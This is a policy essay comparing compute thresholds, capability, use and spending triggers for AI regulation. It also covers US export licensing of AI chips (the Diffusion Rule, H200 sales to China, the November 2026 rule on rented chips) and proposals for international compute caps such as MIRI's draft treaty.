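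Capability is much closer than compute to what people fear, but it makes a poor trigger for regulation. Capability tests come too late for rules about how to secure or supervise training, and they are easier to game than compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might lower a model's score on a benchmark without making the model much less capable, whereas cutting compute usually does reduce capability.

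Ball and Ramakrishnan, who dislike compute thresholds, make a stronger objection to regulating by capability instead. If finding a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one, and the public now relies on these companies for most of what it knows about the dangers. Compute thresholds are less open to this problem, because a developer that skips the tests can still hardly avoid knowing how many chips it rented.

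If capability alone decided which models the law covered, every developer would have to test its models to find out whether the law applied, including start-ups whose models pose no serious risk. Exempting those start-ups would require a cheaper way to screen models, which would bring back something like a compute threshold.

Governments can also judge models case by case, without publishing a test. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) says the Trump administration is regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, developers can't easily game the criteria, but it is also impossible to plan to meet them.

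### Regulating uses

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings suggests regulating how people use AI. Such rules can apply to small models as readily as to large ones, without anyone having to count computing operations. Defenders of compute thresholds accept rules on use for many purposes. Heim and Koessler, for example, would address discrimination in hiring and education mainly by regulating how organisations use AI systems.

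Ball and Ramakrishnan looked at a Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators were considering until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad. Such requirements fall on thousands of organisations, many of which know little about how the model works. Companies would also have an incentive to argue that their software only assisted a decision rather than making it.

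Rules on how a model is used apply only once someone uses it. That is too late if the danger arises during training or if a thief has copied the weights. Users are also poorly placed to discover that a model is deceiving them.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development (R&D) for advanced general AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They think AI is more like banking than like drugs. American law mostly regulates drugs product by product, because a drug doesn't change once it has left the factory, but a bank's failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI companies likewise keep changing their models, and a weakness in one system can spread to others.

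A spending trigger can take effect early, because companies set budgets before they build models. It also avoids arguments over when an updated model counts as a new one. A covered company could report regularly on any major new capabilities and its precautions. The burden would fall on few companies, perhaps five to ten in the United States.

A company might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that it would be obvious with so few companies involved. The definition of the spending looks more vulnerable. Their sample text counts work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models with broad, roughly human-level reasoning, and a large technology company could dispute for years which of its engineers were doing such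 work.

A bigger problem for the critics as a group is that a $1 billion spending trigger would also miss dangerous small models, unless a big company made them. Hooker, Newsom, and Gupta and colleagues all worry that compute thresholds miss such models. The spending trigger would also exempt a small company that trained a very large model on donated or subsidised chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the biggest developers will need special rules anyway. They also allow that the trigger could be spending on compute alone, which would still regulate compute, but in dollars per company instead of operations per model.

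An industry body with legal powers could also regulate developers directly. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation that the executive branch is considering. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then the federal courts. The rules would still need to define a frontier developer.

### How the states combine triggers

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, exactly a year later. In between, a group led at his request by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to make it possible to replace the metric as well as the number. SB 53 also imposes lighter duties on developers. It mainly requires transparency and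 incident reports, while SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages from a developer that failed to take reasonable care. Much of the opposition to the threshold may have been opposition to the duties attached to it.

SB 1047 had gained a second test, a training cost of at least $100 million, to keep it from reaching smaller developers as compute got cheaper. SB 53 instead reserves its heavier duties for developers that also pass the $500 million revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan called a similar hybrid a sensible intermediate step. Under that hybrid, a developer comes under the law because of its model, and its duties can then cover the company's wider conduct.

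Requiring companies to meet both tests leaves two gaps, which are also in New York's act. A rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer under the law, however capable those models are. A laboratory with billions from investors but few customers can train above the threshold and still avoid the heavier duties, because its revenue is low. A test based on R&D spending would catch the second company.

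The independent audits in Illinois' SB 315 can check a company's procedures as well as its models, so they fit the argument for regulating developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and international frameworks and found that they broadly agree on duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, but differ on what to govern.

### Legal objections in the United States

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, support regulating compute but expect trouble over privacy and trade secrets, especially if the government requires chips to report on their own use. They cite the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help open the iPhone of a suspected terrorist in San Bernardino. Apple fought the demand, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could hear the case, so it is still unclear whether the government can compel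 a company to give it this kind of access. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that chips should record very little, such as whether a run passed the threshold or snapshots of the model's weights. Companies would presumably find the first much easier to accept, since the weights are what they most want to protect from theft. A developer's own report of its training compute reveals far less than either kind of access.

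Another problem is who may set and change the threshold. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point to two developments in American law. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. All sides agree that a compute threshold needs regular updating, so a federal law would have to say plainly that an agency may update it. But both developments are at least as much of a problem for the alternatives, because an agency that ranks models on a changing index of risk, or decides which capabilities are dangerous, uses much more discretion than one that applies a number written by Congress.

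Pistillo and colleagues argue in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that, under existing law, judges and regulators could also treat training compute as a sign of how risky a system is, even without any threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with the same compute threshold may count compute differently, for example by including or leaving out failed runs, so a model could be covered by the law in one state but not in another. Congress could settle this by passing a single standard that overrides state laws. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), the Trump administration issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to override state AI laws, then released a legislative framework for Congress in March 2026. These efforts challenge the states' power to regulate AI, so replacing a compute threshold with a revenue or spending test would not protect a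 state law from them.

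## The case for and against allocating chips by export licence

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular customer. Officials can ask where the product is going, attach conditions or refuse. Licensing AI chips therefore means deciding who should get them. American policy has changed several times since 2022. The current rules bar sales of the best chips to China, allow sales of older ones under certain conditions, and limit what Chinese companies may rent abroad.

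### Refusal for China, quotas for most of the world

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for selling advanced chips, and computers that contain them, to China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the controls to cover weaker chips and replaced one of the performance tests. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it also effectively extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from bringing chips in through third countries. From November 2023 an exporter also needed a licence to supply a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Singapore. BIS normally refuses such applications.

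President Biden's officials went much further in their last week in office. On 15 January 2025 they published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that the rule also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

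A buyer's access to chips depended on its country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, SIA fire back at US export restrictions on AI GPUs* described three tiers shortly before the release. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, would have nearly free access. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes would get almost nothing. The rest of the world, including Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Latin America, would face national caps. BIS set the cap at 790 million TPP per country through 2027, and gave no figures for later years because it expected technology and politics to change.

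Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year per customer, did not need a licence. The exemption was meant to spare universities and research organisations the paperwork.

Big orders could avoid the national cap if the buyer was an approved data-centre operator, a status that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created in 2024 and now divided in two. Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for universal approval, which let them build in many countries. They could put no more than 25% of their total computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies from almost anywhere else could apply for national approval, which gave them their own allocation in one host country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence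 Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips a company bought under an ordinary licence counted towards the host country's cap, but chips it bought after gaining approval did not.

Applicants had to meet American standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting, ownership and supply chains, as well as human rights, according to The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025). The cap therefore also worked as a bargaining tool, because a country could get more chips if its data centres accepted these standards.

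The rule was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Companies had until the 15th of that month to comply with most of the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, which left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad had survived. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it had, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

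### Conditional sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to China. The H200 is an H100 with the same TPP but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now considers each application for chips of this class on its merits.

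The conditions in the Federal Register text amount to another kind of quota. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to users in the United States. If American customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers may receive up to 500,000. China's allowance will presumably stop growing once American buyers have moved on to newer chips. The exports must not take foundry capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the chips must be tested in the United States before export. Chips made in Taiwan would presumably pay a 25% tariff when they arrive for that testing, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

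The conditions on American supply resemble the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had helped to defeat a few weeks earlier. The bill would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before anyone could sell them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support.

So far the offer has had little effect. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling H200s under licence, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Congress may also withdraw the offer. In early December its leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three bills, said together they would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from going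 to China and require exported chips to carry tags showing which country they are in. The defence bill had not yet passed.

### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in a neighbouring country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Data centres there could legally sell computing time to Chinese customers, at least as BIS then enforced the law.

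A new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is meant to stop this. It took effect on 19 November 2026, when it appeared in the Federal Register (document 2026-23529, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*). It is an interim final rule, so companies must follow it while BIS takes comments, until 19 January 2027.

The rule's main provision covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre that it knows gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides each application on its merits,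 so it can still allow these rentals.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a rental among several buildings. Sites count as one if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data to work as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally. A company that rented 500 H100s in each of three linked data centres would be over the threshold. It is less clear how to count several customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a total for all the covered companies at a site, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each group of related customers. A data centre with ten small Chinese tenants might need a licence on the first reading but not the second.

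A supplier "knows" about a prohibited use if it is aware of a high probability of one. To show it did not know, the supplier must obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to identify their customers and report the risky ones to the government. BIS has instead put much of the burden on the chip supplier, which loses the sale if the data centre's answers are inadequate.

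The checks also have to go beyond the customer that signs the contract. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers a customer from any other country that uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or that supplies models to one. Read literally, the rule could cover a European software firm that has one Chinese client and rents enough chips.

The duties continue after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Spain buys chips to serve local banks and rents them to a Chinese developer two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Whoever holds the chips at that point needs a licence, even if another company imported them. Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue.

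American cloud companies get no exemption for their data centres abroad. But export law applies to goods that leave the country, so this rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Virginia. That is an odd gap if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese developers.

The main exemption is for recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content, as online shops and social media companies do. The data centre must provide the chips only for this purpose, and the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks were done. Systems that generate text, images, video or software do not qualify. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so customers could exploit the exemption by disguising their workloads. Katten also points out that the rule appears to contradict itself, because its introduction says that operators serving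 recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence.

BIS has also announced a new reading of its 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed country. BIS now says the phrase always included a company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. This older 50% test and the new TPP test cover different data centres. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the company uses only 10% of its capacity, but that amounts to about 15.8 million TPP and requires a licence under the new test. A data centre that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to such a company provides only 9.5 million TPP, but needs a licence under the older test because 600 chips are 60% of its capacity.

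Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and it will take into account the quality of their export controls and their cooperation with American investigators. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, and the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Holland & Knight says the rule also adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but other law firms' summaries mention only the five countries.

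A Chinese company might also design its own chip and have a foreign foundry make it. The rule removes some of the arguments a foundry could make that such a chip fell outside the controls, and it requires a licence for certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. Israeli designers are among those affected, because Israel is not among the countries whose companies can qualify as authorised.

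The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, small-order exemption, scheme for approved data-centre operators and control on model weights. Buyers in most of the world can again buy American chips without a quota, as long as they do not serve large customers from the listed countries.

### What the limits mean in H100s

An H100 scores 15,832 TPP, so the old cap of 790 million TPP per country was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. The new threshold of 12 million TPP covers at most 757. Nvidia's newer B300 scores about 54,000 TPP, so fewer of them fit within each limit.

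| Limit | TPP | H100s within the limit | B300s within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cap, 2025–2027 (never enforced) | 790 million | 49,898 | 14,629 |
| Small orders, per customer per year (never enforced) | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 498 |
| Remote access by companies from listed countries (in force) | 12 million | 757 | 222 |

The national cap was about 66 times as large as the new threshold, but it covered all buyers in a country combined, except for approved operators and small orders. A cap of 49,900 H100s would have been about 3% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Under the new threshold, Malaysians can use any number of chips in Malaysia once the supplier has its licence, and only companies from the listed countries face a limit on what they can use.

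On the same assumptions as before (10^15 operations per second for each chip and 40% utilisation), 757 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 49,900 H100s would take about six days. So a Chinese company that stays under the new threshold at one data centre could fine-tune models or serve a modest number of users there, but could hardly train a frontier model. But it could rent 757 H100s at each of 20 unrelated data centres, for a total of more than 15,000, though it could not easily use them for a single training run. BIS would also have trouble noticing, because each supplier checks only the data centres it sells to.

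Because these limits are fixed amounts of TPP, they allow fewer chips as each chip gets faster. This is not a problem if the purpose is to limit computing power. But the leading developers' stocks of computing power keep growing, so a country held to a fixed cap until 2027 would have fallen further behind them each year.

### The case for allocation by licence

Supporters of licensing think that refusing to sell chips to China achieves little if everyone else can buy without limit. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Diffusion Rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was among the largest customers of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some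 of this was for American companies, but he thought a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. These are one analyst's estimates, and data-centre customers cannot be identified from power capacity alone, but National Law Review's account of the region's chip imports lends his view some support.

Members of both parties in Congress have made a similar argument. When Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a cloud security bill in June 2026, Gottheimer said China should not be able to dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy", as *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports. Their bill would do little more than let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse.

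A worldwide licence could also influence where companies build the largest clusters. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told ChinaTalk that most of them were in the United States and that the Biden administration wanted to keep it that way. Refusing licences for China would not be enough to do this, and a government that worries about where frontier models are trained, or how well their weights are protected, has reason to care about a giant data centre in a friendly country too. The Diffusion Rule sought to address this by limiting where approved operators could put their computing power, but the November rule has no similar limits.

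Governments can also use licences to bargain. A buyer who needs permission may agree to inspections or better security in exchange. The Biden administration would have offered countries more chips for meeting its standards, and under the November rule BIS will consider how well each of the five countries cooperates. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule mentions import restrictions and blacklisting as possible responses to countries that tolerate evasion. It also reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The minister said this the week before BIS released the rule, so the rule can't have prompted it, though general pressure from Washington may have.

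This bargaining depends on American chips being scarce and the alternatives limited, which for now lets the United States ask for a lot. But officials can also trade away the security purpose of licensing for revenue or diplomatic favours. The 25% tariff on H200s for China, for example, raises money but does not make the chips less useful to a Chinese developer.

### The objections of industry and buyers abroad

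Nvidia publicly opposed the Diffusion Rule before it was final. Its vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called AI "mainstream computing", as essential as electricity, and accused the outgoing administration of constraining its successor. The company said in a blog post, covered by Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), that the rule would not improve American security and would stifle competition by imposing bureaucracy on most of the world.

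The complaint about scope is fair. A company building a big data centre in Poland or Mexico is unlikely to be a front for the Chinese military, yet the Diffusion Rule would have made it compete for a share of a national quota or go through an American approval process. The exemption for small orders would not have helped a large data centre, and becoming an approved operator meant meeting demanding security standards. But Nvidia's claim that the rule would do nothing for security goes too far, because a cap on chip exports to Malaysia would have limited how many chips Chinese companies could rent there.

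The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, objects mainly because controls could reduce those companies' revenue. Its *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) say that customers abroad account for more than 80% of American chip sales, and that these sales fund the research that keeps American companies ahead. If controls reduce sales, the SIA argues, companies will have less money for research and foreign competitors will catch up.

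The effect is probably small for AI chips at present. The 80% covers chips of every kind, most of which the rules don't touch, and demand for AI chips exceeds what TSMC can make, so Nvidia can usually sell a chip to someone else if BIS refuses a licence. If supply catches up with demand, every refused licence will become a lost sale, and customers who turned to another supplier in the meantime may not return. But some of Nvidia's most serious competition comes from its own American customers, for reasons unrelated to export controls. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan report that Nvidia's share of leading AI developers' future computing agreements has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% between 2023 and 2025, as those developers turn to their own chips and other suppliers.

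The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) distinguishes between complying with export controls and building them into the product. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) supports action against illegal diversion but opposes a general requirement to put untested security mechanisms on chips.

Countries that buy chips have a different complaint. Under the Diffusion Rule, Washington would have decided how much advanced computing power a friendly country could have, and its companies would have had to satisfy American officials to get more. The November rule drops the national quotas, but a Malaysian company now needs a licence to receive advanced chips in Malaysia, while the local subsidiary of an American company does not. That gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in five large markets. BIS could reply that American courts have jurisdiction over an American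 parent company and that the monthly reports show where its chips go. But a local company that offered the same reports would still need a licence, so the rule depends on nationality as well as on risk. Singapore and Malaysia have said they are investigating whether companies illegally sent servers on to other countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), and they may feel that this has earned them better treatment.

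Frequent rule changes are themselves a burden, because a data centre takes years to plan and pay for. An operator in Southeast Asia who ordered chips in 2025 to rent to Chinese customers would have heard in January of that year that a national cap was coming, in May that it was not, and in November 2026 that the business needed a licence within 90 days. Katten advises lenders to add export-control checks to their underwriting even for projects in allied countries. The burden falls on honest operators as well as careless ones, and BIS could have avoided some of it by replacing the Diffusion Rule when it dropped it.

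According to NDTV Profit, Nvidia has set its own limit and will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This matches the proportion in BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule but is looser than the 12 million TPP threshold for any large data centre. Under Nvidia's policy, a buyer with 100,000 H100s could rent 40,000 to Chinese companies, about 53 times what the threshold allows without a licence.

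### Whether BIS may regulate rented compute

American export law gives BIS authority over goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. A customer who rents a chip remotely receives none of these. BIS took this position in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the agency as saying that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

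The Remote Access Security Act would settle the matter by extending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that the existing physical controls do not cover such access. According to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House passed the bill by a very large majority in mid-January 2026. The Senate had still not passed it as of mid-November. BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. WilmerHale therefore finds it notable that BIS went ahead with the rule before the bill became law, and considers it unclear whether the agency may impose every part of the rule.

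BIS tries to get around the problem by regulating the chip instead of the rental. It may refuse to license a chip's export because of what the buyer plans to do with it, which is an ordinary use of export controls. The rule seems fairly secure on this basis for new sales, since there is a shipment to license and the seller can find out about the customers beforehand.

This reasoning is harder to apply to chips that are already abroad. When a data centre starts renting to a Chinese company, the hardware doesn't move and nobody new takes possession of it, yet BIS calls the change of use a transfer. The 90-day deadline for existing data centres has an even weaker legal basis, because WilmerHale could not find which prohibition in the regulations these licences would lift. A court could uphold the rule for new sales and strike down these parts. Chinese companies could then go on renting chips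 installed before November 2026, though those chips would gradually lose value as newer ones appeared.

BIS says that renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company has needed a licence since its 2023 rule, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. This claim may be the hardest to defend. National Law Review openly mocks it, understandably, because the 2023 text did not mention rented computing and BIS had published advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules. Operators must now choose between reporting themselves for breaking a rule that they may reasonably have thought did not apply and keeping quiet at the risk of a later penalty. A judge would also have less reason to accept BIS's reading over an operator's, because the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in 2024.

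Supporters of the rule can answer that Congress often passes laws to remove doubt about powers an agency already has, so the Remote Access Security Act does not prove that BIS lacked authority. Passing the bill would end the argument, but it was not one of the three that Eastland reported as cleared for the defence bill in early December. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and the rule will have to depend on the 2018 law alone.

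## The case for hard international limits on compute

Reporting rules allow a developer to train a model of any size as long as it files the required reports. Export licences restrict who can buy chips, but not how much computing power approved buyers can accumulate. Some researchers want governments to agree on a limit on computing power that applies to everyone, because they fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. They think that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that a single one built anywhere could end human civilisation. If they are right, knowing who is training the largest models, or ensuring that the company is American, would do little to prevent the danger.

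The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to set such a ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty's restrictions would last until researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The paper presents the text as an illustration and its numbers as best guesses.

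### What the draft agreement would ban

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to report it beforehand, open its code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission.

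A ban with a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, would apply to post-training, the further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop people from making large improvements to them.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is very low by current standards. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in California and New York. Crossing those thresholds only places legal duties on the developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. If all the chips that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could work as one machine at 40% utilisation,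 they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 24 minutes.

People could keep running existing models, and companies could keep their chips. The treaty's technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as training medical or self-driving systems, even if they exceeded the compute limit.

Like Heim and Koessler, Scher and colleagues use compute because capability tests come too late. Nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. MIRI admits the thresholds are still a gamble. The ban assumes nobody could build ASI with 10^24 FLOP using the methods available when the treaty begins. The monitoring threshold assumes nobody could build it with 10^22 FLOP, even using methods researchers discover illegally later.

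### Why a cap on runs needs a cap on unregistered chips

A training run leaves no public trace of its size, so inspectors can enforce a cap only if they know where the chips are and how they are being used. Anyone with enough hidden chips could ignore the cap. Limiting the combined speed of unregistered chips sets a minimum time for a secret run to exceed it.

Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement under which any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would register these groups within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

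An H100 performs up to 989 × 10^12 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, so they need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed, and 50% utilisation. Their rule counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who uses lower precision can finish sooner but can't reduce the run's counted FLOP.

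The delay shrinks quickly with more chips. Under the slower assumptions, 100 unregistered H100s would reach the banned amount of compute in under ten months, 1,000 in 29 days and 10,000 in about three days. BIS now limits Chinese tenants of a foreign data centre to 757 H100s, which is 47 times the treaty's limit and would be useless for enforcing a cap of this kind.

An owner might also spread chips among many small sites. Twenty groups of 15 H100s, each too small to require registration, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 weeks if they could train one model without losing speed. The agreement would therefore count chips as one group if they worked on a job together or had connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, a speed that homes and ordinary offices don't have. It would also limit the group's total memory, since training a large model over slow connections is easier when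 each site can hold more of it.

The 16-chip limit is much better at preventing secret violations of the ban than secret runs in the monitored band. Sixteen chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in one to three weeks, so someone could secretly complete a run that should have had inspectors present. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think such small runs pose little danger with today's methods. Finding the chips is a bigger difficulty. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters to become hard to find somewhere below 1,000 chips.

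### How other proposals set the limit

Other advocates of a cap would set it much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that gave a number. One is the MIRI draft, and the others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025).

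| Proposal | Training banned above | Lighter controls above | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

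The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. Their paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite as a trigger for closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, later listed it as a ban.

Aguirre would limit both the computation used to train an AI system and the speed at which people may run the finished system. His speed limit of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, would affect only enormous systems. *A Narrow Path* proposes a limit of 10^19 operations per second and a cap of 10^27 operations on training runs. If the speed limit applies to training clusters, it is the stricter of the two, because a cluster running at that speed would need more than three years to reach the cap.

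The bans differ by a factor of 1,000 partly because their authors disagree about where danger begins. Scher and colleagues think current models may already be close to dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research without help, so they want to keep new models behind the present frontier. Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while allowing powerful tools that people control. His *Keep the Future Human* argues that a hard cap could probably prevent runaway superintelligence, but accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems might still get through.

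The proposals also differ in how much they allow for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 1,000 in a little over six years, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2032 might match one trained with 10^27 in 2026. Someone who expects slower progress, or expects governments to lower the cap promptly, can propose a higher starting cap. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect a year or two after publication, and it chose a lower cap partly to allow for progress in the meantime.

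*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the same level as the MIRI draft. Two years later, the figure in Miotti's *A Narrow Path* was 1,000 times higher, although better algorithms should have pushed it down. By then the frontier had moved up, and a ban at the old level would have caught many more models. That may explain the change, but it also suggests that these numbers depend on what seems politically possible as well as on estimates of danger.

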